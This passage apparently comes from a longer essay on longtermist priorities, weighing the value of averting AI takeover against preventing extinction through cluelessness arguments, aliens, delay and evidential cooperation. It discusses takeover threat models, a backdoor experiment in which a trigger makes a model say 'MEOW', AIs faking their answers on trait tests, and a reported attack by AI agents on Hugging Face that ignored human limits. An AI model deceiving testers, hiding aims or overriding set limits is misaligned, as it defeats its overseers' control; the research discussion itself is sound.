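The best-known version of this argument, in *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019), compares two charities. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a young child's life for about $4,500. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends about $7,500 on average to grant a critically ill child's wish. The first charity seems obviously better for anyone who wants to do as much good as possible.

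But bed nets might also affect population, economic growth and the environment, and so very slightly change the risk of human extinction. On Bostrom's estimates of how many people could live in the future, changing that risk by even a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would matter far more than the lives saved today. We can't rule out, on our evidence, that bed nets increase the risk. Mogensen concludes that, under some reasonable probabilities, donating to Make-A-Wish is better.

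He combines this with the maximality rule, which permits an act unless some alternative beats it on every set of probabilities. It follows that someone who cares only about the impartial good needn't prefer bed nets to wishes. He admits he can't prove that reasonable probabilities are that spread out, and relies on the intuition that they are. He also claims only that we can't rule out the maximality rule, not that it is correct. He is inclined to believe that the usual recommendations are right, but doesn't know how to defend them.

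Mogensen expects the same problem to affect work on extinction risks, including those from AI. He says there is no good evidence that such efforts achieve their long-run aims, and little prospect of getting any. Someone could share this doubt about whether the work succeeds and still be sure that a world without a takeover would be better.

He also assumes that a lower risk of extinction would be good. *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* argues that he understates our uncertainty by ignoring what aliens would do in humanity's place. Suppose aliens would recover between 3% and 84% of the resources humanity would have used, and would create between −0.2 and 1 units of value per unit of resources. If human control is again worth between 0.1 and 1, averting an extinction that leaves no successor is worth between −0.74 and 1.17. This uncertainty about aliens matters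 much less for averting a takeover.

Mogensen discusses a different rule that would give a verdict, because it judges each act by its lowest expected value. In the AI example, that value is 0.1 for human control and −0.2 for the takeover, so the rule favours human control. But it would favour the takeover if the evidence allowed an expected value of −0.5 for human control. Mogensen also thinks rationality can't require the extreme pessimism of this rule.

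### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Even imprecise credences need a list of outcomes to apply to, and Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we don't have an adequate one. "Misaligned AI takes over" covers a future full of paperclips, one in which the AI leaves humans 1% of the reachable universe, and many others that nobody can describe well enough to evaluate. Other possibilities haven't occurred to anyone. He calls both problems unawareness.

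In the third post of a 2025 series, DiGiovanni (*3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*) applies this to AI control, restricting what AIs can do so that they are safe even if they are misaligned. He sorts futures by who shapes them: AIs that have disempowered humanity, relatively benevolent humans, relatively malevolent humans, or anything else, including aliens. He then gives wide ranges for the value of each kind of future and for how AI control work would change its probability. He says he made the numbers up, since his point is that nobody can justify narrower ranges.

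He shows how easily the sign can change with three pairs of cases. Within each pair, only the assumption in the first column differs:

| What differs between the two cases | Result if it goes well | Result if it goes badly |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolent humans are worth 2, or only 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The work lowers the chance of an AI-run future by half a percentage point, or raises it by that much | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
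| The averted AI-run futures all go to benevolent humans, or mostly to other outcomes | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

Only the first row is about whether averting a takeover is good. In both of its cases, the AI's future is worth 0.7, so the bad result requires it to be 3.5 times as good as a future controlled by benevolent humans. The row also assumes that only half of averted takeovers lead to benevolent human control, and that nearly all the others lead to something worth zero. A future controlled by benevolent humans would therefore have to be about twice as good as the AI's for averting a takeover to be neutral.

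DiGiovanni argues that such an AI is possible. Humans and AIs might differ in how much they reflect before settling on their values and in how well they cooperate, and he wonders whether humans might be unusually stubborn about philosophy. He also thinks dealings with aliens could affect the comparison in ways nobody can predict. These possibilities are real, but someone would still have to explain why a reasonable person could expect them to favour the AI on balance.

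The other two rows are about whether safety work achieves its aim. Safety work might, for example, make AI companies complacent or worsen a race that ends in war. In the second row, the AI's future is worth nothing and the future of aliens or others is worth 0.5, so the work does harm by making an AI more likely to take galaxies that would otherwise have gone to them.

DiGiovanni doesn't think we can assume that considerations nobody has thought of resemble the known ones, because people may be quicker to notice ideas that fit their interests or make their work look worthwhile. Taking account of aliens considerably lowered the estimated value of averting extinction, and someone who expects more discoveries like that has good reason to distrust today's estimates.

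The estimate for takeover has been more stable than the one for extinction. For averting a takeover to be harmful, the unknown considerations would have to contribute less than −0.89 on average. If there were a 10% chance that an important consideration was missing, that consideration would have to be worth about −8.9, almost nine times as bad as the human future is good. Considerations that large do exist, although this sounds implausible. For example, the possibility of running minds on computers raised Bostrom's estimate of future lives by a factor of a million billion.

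### Must we act on our best guess anyway?

DiGiovanni's 2026 summary of the argument, also called *Cluelessness*, has three steps. First, to prefer one act on impartial grounds, we must expect that a version of ourselves who could weigh all the consequences would prefer it too. Second, if our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we can't say what that version would prefer. Third, our understanding of effects across the cosmos is that coarse.

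An online competition in August 2026 drew 76 essays in reply to the summary, which had set out what critics should attack. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the judges saw some promise in the winning entries but hadn't significantly changed their minds and didn't award the largest prize. The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the critics are wrong.

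One common reply is that we can't avoid choosing, since letting a takeover happen is also a choice, and we can hardly choose sensibly without some view of which option is better. Greaves describes a sceptic who thinks a rational person settles on definite probabilities and maximizes expected value, and she allows that the sceptic may be right. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, treats our probabilities in such cases as fragile, meaning that new information could easily change them, though a fragile estimate can still be our best one.

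Imprecise credences can also lead people to turn down free money. Suppose you think the chance of rain is somewhere between 10% and 80%. One bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. A second bet reverses these payoffs. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet looks good at some probabilities in your range and bad at others, so the maximality rule lets you refuse them one after the other. Someone with a single probability of rain would always take at least one.

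DiGiovanni answers that such arguments assume the rational choice at one point in a series can't depend on the rest of the series. He finds that assumption much less plausible than the first step of his own argument. Someone who remembers refusing the first bet might reasonably accept the second. He also says that having to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for what we choose.

A commenter on his summary proposed a wager in favour of following our best guess. We should follow it if the argument for cluelessness is wrong, and we lose nothing by following it if the argument is right, because impartial considerations then don't favour any alternative. But people have other reasons for acting, such as honesty or loyalty to their families, and those might favour something else. *A case for ignoring unawareness* defends a pragmatic reply but acknowledges this objection. It adds that it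 isn't clear what ignoring unawareness would mean in practice, since it might involve buying bed nets or trying to include as many strange considerations as possible.

None of this determines which best guess to use. One careful person might value the human future at 0.5 and the AI's at 0.05, while another values them at 0.4 and 0.6. Both could be consistent and accept every good bet, yet confidently act on opposite conclusions about whether averting takeover is good.

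### Do the wide ranges ignore real evidence?

The second of those people may not be reasonable. It's easy to confuse the range of possible outcomes with the range of expected values that the evidence allows. An AI might create a future worth 0.8, but expecting 0.8 on average is a much stronger claim. If an AI's future could be worth at most 1, that expectation requires at least an 80% chance that the AI does well.

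We have evidence against that. As Shah's toy model illustrated, an AI whose aims ignored what we value would be very unlikely to promote it by chance, and also unlikely to pursue exactly what we most want to prevent. Suppose this limits the AI's expected value to between −0.05 and 0.05. If human control is worth between 0.1 and 1, averting the takeover is worth between 0.05 and 1.05, so it is good under every permitted set of probabilities.

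Greaves and MacAskill make a similar argument about spending on AI safety. In a passage DiGiovanni quotes, they doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities implies that such work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. DiGiovanni thinks they greatly underestimate how often the work could backfire, but his objection is again mainly about whether it prevents takeovers.

The argument from aims has two gaps. Developers choose an AI's aims with some regard to us, so its future could be much better or much worse than a random one. The argument also puts no limit on how bad human control might be. If someone who gives great weight to suffering thinks the expected value of human control could be as low as −0.1, averting the takeover is worth between −0.15 and 1.05, so the sign is again unknown.

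Even then, it isn't obvious that one extreme set of probabilities should be able to block a conclusion that all the others support. Magnus Vinding argues that there is no sharp line between reasonable and unreasonable probabilities, and that some are just better justified than others (Vinding, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*). Under the maximality rule, however, the conclusion can depend entirely on whether the least justified probabilities barely count as reasonable. If averting a takeover is good on nearly all the well-supported probabilities, it seems strange to suspend judgment because of a few that barely qualify. But Vinding's approach needs a way to measure how well supported probabilities are, and people who disagree about AI's values may disagree about that too.

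*The Train to Arbitraryland* raises a related doubt about when our understanding becomes too coarse for us to trust a best guess. DiGiovanni thinks we should stop trusting one when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks this rarely happens when we choose a present for a friend, but always happens when we try to improve the universe.

Greaves notes that many ordinary decisions have the structure of complex cluelessness. People choosing a career or deciding whether to have children face strong reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, yet most manage to decide and don't feel clueless. Perhaps we should treat averting a takeover the same way, but people making those ordinary decisions can learn from others who have already made them, and we have no past cases of a civilization filling a galaxy to learn from.

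### Setting aside what we can't judge

We may also be able to act well without resolving any of this. Suppose an act would clearly help the people it affects today, but we have no idea whether its distant effects are good or bad. Bracketing is the proposal that we should ignore the effects we are clueless about and decide based on the rest. Aldred and Tremlett report that another of the essays that won second prize defends a version centred on individual people.

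If we set aside effects on distant galaxies, the harm a takeover would do to people alive today is a strong reason to avert it. DiGiovanni similarly says that his argument doesn't undermine other values, such as compassion and rules against dishonesty, and that these can still guide people who are clueless about the total consequences of their actions.

But bracketing can give different answers depending on how we group the effects. Suppose an act would affect two galaxies. Its effect on the first could be anything from −1 to 1 units of good, and its effect on the second is always 0.1 minus its effect on the first. If we consider each galaxy separately, we are clueless about both and ignore them, even though the act is certain to do 0.1 units of good in total. Someone who ignores the far future because they can't judge each part of it might therefore miss a comparison they could have made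 by considering the parts together.

A total utilitarian who uses bracketing also has to decide as if humanity's share of the universe, which might be hundreds of millions of galaxies, didn't matter. That may be the best anyone can do, but it means giving up on finding out whether a human-guided future would be better than what would replace it.

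## Which decisions depend on the answer?

A takeover would harm people alive today whoever filled the galaxies afterwards, though researchers disagree about how many would die.

In comments on Hutchinson's *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (2026), MacAskill estimated that if AI disempowered humanity, the species would have a more than 50% chance, and maybe 80%, of surviving past 2100. Today's civilization needs about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so humans could survive if a few AIs cared about them slightly. But the species could survive even if most people died. Another commenter thought a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%.

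Barnett thinks alignment work may be roughly neutral for a total utilitarian but is clearly valuable for anyone who cares mainly about people alive now, since AIs that shared human preferences would want to keep those people alive. He also considers it clearly valuable for people who want the human species to continue for its own sake, although he rejects that view as a prejudice. Someone could therefore accept everything he says about AI values and still support alignment work, as he does.

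### Acting without knowing which moral view is right

Most people aren't certain that total utilitarianism is true, and few care only about people alive now. One way to handle this uncertainty is a moral parliament, in which each moral view gets seats in proportion to how likely you think it is to be correct, and the delegates bargain and vote. Suppose total utilitarians hold half the seats, and delegates who care only about people alive now hold the other half. If the total utilitarians can't tell whether humans or AIs would use the galaxies better, they have no reason to vote either way, and the other half will vote to avert the takeover.

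The obvious alternative is to multiply each moral view's probability by how much is at stake on that view. Total utilitarians think hundreds of millions of galaxies are at stake, so their view would dominate even if it had only a 1% chance of being correct. If they slightly preferred AI successors, that preference would outweigh eight billion lives. Few people would accept this, and there is no agreed way to compare stakes between moral views.

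Cooperating with other people is another reason to avert a takeover. Billions of people don't want to lose control of the world, and they would reasonably treat any help for a takeover as an attack. Someone who suspects that AIs would make better use of the galaxies could instead try to persuade others to give AIs a share of them later, and a takeover would end that discussion.

### Extinction or takeover?

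The choice between preventing extinction and preventing takeover depends partly on what would replace humanity, but usually more on how likely each disaster is. Suppose a pandemic or war that leaves no successor has a 0.5% chance of happening, an AI takeover has a 10% chance, and a project could cut either risk by a tenth. The project could lower the chance of extinction by 0.05 percentage points or the chance of takeover by 1 percentage point.

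If the galaxies would otherwise stay empty and the AI's future is worthless, working to avert AI takeover is about 22 times as valuable as working on the pandemic. This allows for a 10% chance that people who survived the pandemic would lose control to AI. With the best guesses for AIs and aliens, it is 27 times as valuable. If aliens are as good as humans and would take up 70% of humanity's share of the galaxies, it is 100 times as valuable.

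These differences could change the decision if preventing extinction were much cheaper. For example, if cutting extinction risk by a tenth cost a thirtieth as much, it would be the better investment in the first two cases but not in the third.

MacAskill thinks there is less than a 1% chance that anything before 2100 will permanently prevent life from Earth spreading to the stars, partly because another technological species would probably evolve. A commenter asked whether he had allowed for mirror life (hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules) or weapons not yet invented. If the chance of extinction were 5%, working to prevent takeover would be only two to ten times as valuable as working to prevent extinction.

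### Whether to delay AI

People alive now could lose a lot from delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when launching superintelligence would be best for them, and leaves out aliens and future generations. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left, and that medicine developed by superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, launching it now gives people longer lives on average than never launching it if

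(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 97%. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, x would have to be below 33%.

A third option is to wait while safety research lowers x. In Bostrom's model, about one person in 40 dies each year before the launch, so another year's wait is worthwhile only if the chance of success rises by about a fortieth of its current value. If x is 10%, it would have to fall to about 7.8% within a year. In most of his cases the best delay is less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. He often favours developing the technology quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully, though he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

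Barnett similarly thinks that delay is probably bad for living people if the chance that AI kills everyone is below one in three. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as a case for rushing ahead, and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom told critics that he wouldn't argue that caring only about existing people is the correct stance, but that it might deserve a caucus in a moral parliament.

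For a total utilitarian, a year's delay loses only about one in five billion of the reachable galaxies. The bigger expected loss comes from the chance that a pandemic or war might end civilization in the meantime. Suppose that chance is 0.1% a year and the chance of a takeover is about 10%. The table shows how much takeover risk would have to fall each year to make waiting worthwhile.

| Assumptions | Value of averting takeover | Value of avoiding extinction while waiting | Fall in takeover risk needed, in percentage points |
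|---|---|---|---|
| No aliens, worthless AI future | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Best guesses | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.075 |
| Aliens as good as humans, worthless AI future | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Best guesses, but AI does 90% as well as humans | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.32 |

Good aliens make delaying AI more attractive, because an extinction during the delay would lose less. But even the largest figure in the last column is far below the 2.2 points needed in Bostrom's model. So unless AIs would use the galaxies better than humans would, whether to delay AI depends much more on whose interests count than on who would fill the galaxies.

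### Making a failed alignment less bad

Some researchers are preparing for alignment to fail, an approach they call Plan B. Finnveden's *Project Ideas* (2024), from Forethought, considers what traits people would want in an AI that took over and how they might influence those traits.

One aim is for the AI to leave humans a small utopia, which would take a tiny fraction of the resources of an AI that controlled galaxies. Another is for the AI to get along with aliens and rival AIs. It would be less dangerous to them if it had no spite, meaning no desire to frustrate what others want. It would also have less reason to fight if each extra galaxy mattered less to it than the last.

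People who fail to align an AI might still be able to choose its other traits. *Plan B* (Stastny 2025) suggests how. An AI that hides its aims may behave well during training whatever those aims are, so training may not settle whether it wants only paperclips or also wants to hurt others. A small influence might then determine which. The parts of the AI that plan may also overlap with the parts that pretend, so training that changes its visible behaviour could change its hidden aims too.

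Stastny tested the idea by training a language model to say "MEOW MEOW MEOW" whenever a prompt contained a trigger. He then trained it to answer ordinary requests in lowercase, without showing it the trigger. When he used the trigger again, the model sometimes gave the same response in lowercase. In later experiments, his team used related methods to make hidden harmful behaviour less harmful, though the models also became slightly more willing to comply with bad requests.

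This is encouraging, but a planted habit is much simpler than a superintelligence's long-term aims. Finnveden points out that it is hard to show an AI the situation that matters, in which humans no longer control it. As a last resort, he suggests training several models and deploying the one that does best on tests of these traits, but a model that knew what the testers wanted could fake its answers. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human controlled* is more hopeful and suggests some morally good traits may be about as easy to train as obedience.

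Stopping a misaligned AI from expanding is a riskier goal than removing spite. On the best guesses, leaving humanity's share of the galaxies to aliens instead of the AI would gain 0.16, less than a fifth of the value of averting the takeover. The gain would disappear if aliens recovered very little of that share or if misaligned AI were worth as much as Christiano guessed.

Riché suggests always training AIs towards the values people would want them to have if alignment failed, and changing those values later if the AIs turn out to be obedient. To discourage expansion, developers might train AIs to care little about distant places or the far future. But Finnveden notes that an AI that cares a great deal about what happens on Earth in the next few years is especially likely to come into conflict with humans. Unlike an AI that wants a billion galaxies, one that wants only Earth can't easily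 spare it. Trying to leave galaxies for aliens in this way could therefore get people on Earth killed.

Removing spite has no such drawback, and it would help humans, aliens and other AIs no matter who ends up with the galaxies. Finnveden thinks it plausible that AIs trained only on zero-sum games are more likely to develop spite, so developers could start by testing whether they are.

A stranger proposal is to use existing radio transmitters to warn alien civilizations never to run a program they receive from Earth, in case a misaligned AI tries to spread that way. The message would also ask them to treat an AI better if it had treated its makers well. The main purpose is to influence the AI, which might be less willing to risk a takeover if it expected to gain less from one, and might spare humans in the hope of better treatment from aliens.

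Critics replied that a signal would need enormous energy to reach anyone, and that aliens able to act on it probably know about Earth already. The warning could also make aliens distrust humans if alignment succeeded. The warning probably wouldn't influence the AI much, since a superintelligence could work out for itself that aliens might punish it.

### Cooperating with civilizations we will never meet

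Evidential cooperation in large worlds could give people another reason to spare resources for aliens. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) explains the idea with a game for 20 people who think alike and can't communicate. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the other 19 players $2, and anyone who defects gets $5.

Whatever the others do, a player earns $5 more by defecting. But each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and only $5 if everyone defects. Because the players think alike, someone who decides to cooperate has evidence that the others will too. Under evidential decision theory, cooperating is better if it raises the chance that each of the others cooperates by more than 5/38, or about 13 percentage points.

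Now suppose the players are civilizations too far apart ever to interact. People on Earth could try to ensure that any AI they lose control of will at least leave room for its alien neighbours. This might do little for human values here, but it would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere are doing the same, and some of those agents will have neighbours who share our values.

In *Implications of evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Finnveden concludes that such cooperation could make getting misaligned AIs to treat aliens well 1.5 to 10 times as valuable. He expects a smaller effect on the value of preventing extinction or takeover.

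This works only if the universe contains many agents who reason as we do and our choices are evidence about theirs. Oesterheld adds that the agents must care about what happens in places they can't reach, and that we must be able to work out what they want and provide it. Our choices must also be evidence about those of agents whose values differ from ours, because agents who share our values would already be trying to do what we want.

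Critics mostly doubt that last link. *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* (DiGiovanni, 2025) argues that agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. If our choices were a tenth as much evidence about agents with alien values as about agents with our own, alien values would deserve about a tenth as much weight. That would lower the value of averting extinction from 0.76 to no lower than 0.69. If our choices were a hundredth as much evidence, the value would hardly change.

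In *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023), Buhler argues that these links are very fragile. The same person might respond differently to an argument depending on their mood or on who presented it, so even near copies might not decide alike. Any aliens whose decisions matched ours would be an unusual group, and Buhler thinks we have little hope of guessing what they value, so someone who made sacrifices for them might lose out.

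Defenders reply in *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* that weak links can add up. If a box holds a million balls and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of being blue, you can be confident that many are blue. This is a good answer to someone who thinks our choices are evidence about too few agents to matter. It is a weaker answer to DiGiovanni, because the links to agents who share our values also add up, and the relative size of the two totals is what matters.

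Christiano guessed that working out what this kind of cooperation requires, and whether anyone could put it into practice, might be 5–10% as valuable as solving alignment. He later thought some of the numbers behind that guess were too low. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject, it is not currently one of the organization's research priorities, although some of the work began there.

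### How priorities have moved

According to Hutchinson, people who care most about the far future used to focus on preventing human extinction, but now more often work on other dangers, such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She attributes this shift partly to changes in the world, such as AI models understanding what people want better than many expected. AI progress has also been fast enough that governments may not adapt in time, but gradual enough that ambitious people can plan to take control. She also thinks the US government is less willing to regulate AI and less respectful of limits on its own power than people might have expected.

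None of these reasons concerns aliens or the value of an AI civilization. Hutchinson also suspects social causes, such as alarm about the people running AI companies and the fact that more people will join a campaign against concentrated power than one against extinction. She isn't sure how much of the shift is justified. She was writing two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. That attack showed that AIs can understand the limits people set and still ignore them.

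MacAskill's explanation does involve the arguments about successors. He thinks that in essentially every takeover the AI would still spread to the stars, so AI safety work affects who guides the future, not whether there is one. But Hutchinson points out that people already argued in the late 2010s that improving the future might matter more than ensuring survival. Anyone who knew the argument then has no new reason to change their mind, although it has since reached more people. Members of an online forum spent a week in March 2025 debating whether to prioritize survival or improving the future, and MacAskill's *Better Futures* series came out the same year.

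He also surveyed people at a meeting on existential security in February 2026. The 16 respondents ranked areas by where a very capable person should work. They put concentration of human power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. Acausal trade, which covers ideas like evidential cooperation, came eighth, and space governance ninth. The sample is tiny, and an area may rank high partly because it is neglected. MacAskill estimates that AI safety still gets 10 to 100 times as much money and labour from this community as preventing AI-enabled concentration of power.

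Grants had been moving towards AI before Riché published his hypotheses about aliens in 2025. He counted grants by Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in effective altruism. Averaged over 2022 to 2024, grants for extinction risks other than AI were about 50% as large as those for AI safety. In 2024, Open Philanthropy gave 4.0% of its total to biosecurity and pandemic preparedness and 18.4% to risks from advanced AI, so biosecurity received about 22% as much as AI. These 2024 figures exclude another 15.7% that went to building up work on catastrophic risks in general, and Riché thinks roughly half of those grants were for AI safety. The rapid progress of AI is a more likely cause of the shift than any argument about who would settle the galaxies.

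Some people still focus on preventing extinction. In May 2026 Pivotal, which runs a fellowship in AI safety, announced a new fellowship in defence against biological threats. One of its staff said that concern for the long-term future was central to his own reasons for supporting the new fellowship.
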